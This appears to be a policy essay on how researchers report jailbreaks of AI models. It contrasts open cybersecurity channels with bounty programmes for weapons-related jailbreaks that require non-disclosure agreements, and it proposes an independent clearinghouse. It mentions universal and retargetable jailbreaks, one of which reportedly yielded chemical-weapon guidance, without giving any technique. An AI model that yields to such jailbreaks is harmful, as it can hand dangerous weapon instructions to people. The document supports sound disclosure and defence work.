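A developer can rate and fix a jailbreak only if someone reports it. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) warned that many researchers do not report the flaws they find in AI systems, or tell only one developer when several developers' systems share the flaw. According to the paper, this happens because researchers lack legal protection and there is no organisation to pass reports on.

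Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that jailbreaks were still difficult to report in August 2026, and that the difficulty depended on the subject. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement, but Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. Researchers can also report the same jailbreak to other companies and publish their findings once they agree on the timing with Anthropic.

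For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI run bounty programmes instead. Researchers must be accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit their findings, which the company grades against private criteria. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks without its permission, even after it has fixed them. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

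Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cybersecurity because of outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk. The timing supports them, since the channel followed the government's intervention. But there is also a reasonable case for more secrecy about weapons. Publishing a software flaw helps defenders fix it, whereas publishing a way to extract weapon instructions does little to help the public protect itself. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that researchers should keep harmful answers and full prompts secret. They object to agreements that also stop researchers from describing a jailbreak in general terms once the company has fixed it, or from warning governments and other affected companies.

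Under this arrangement, the jailbreaks that work on the most subjects and models are the hardest to report to everyone who needs to know. If a retargetable jailbreak works on both malware and pathogens, its finder could report the malware half through an open channel but would have to agree to stay silent indefinitely to report the pathogen half. If it also works on another company's model, the agreement may not clearly allow the finder to tell that company.

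Companies also grade jailbreak reports themselves. They have a reason to understate the severity by calling a jailbreak narrow, because they like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing. Anthropic's description of the Fable 5 jailbreak had some outside support from Moussouris, but most reports get no independent review.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading criteria and to accept reports all year on many kinds of harm. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each jailbreak, notify every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time, and let the finder publish after a limited period. Longpre and Appel proposed a similar centre in 2025, modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has played this role for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released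 FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT's process, but it still depends on AI companies choosing to respond.
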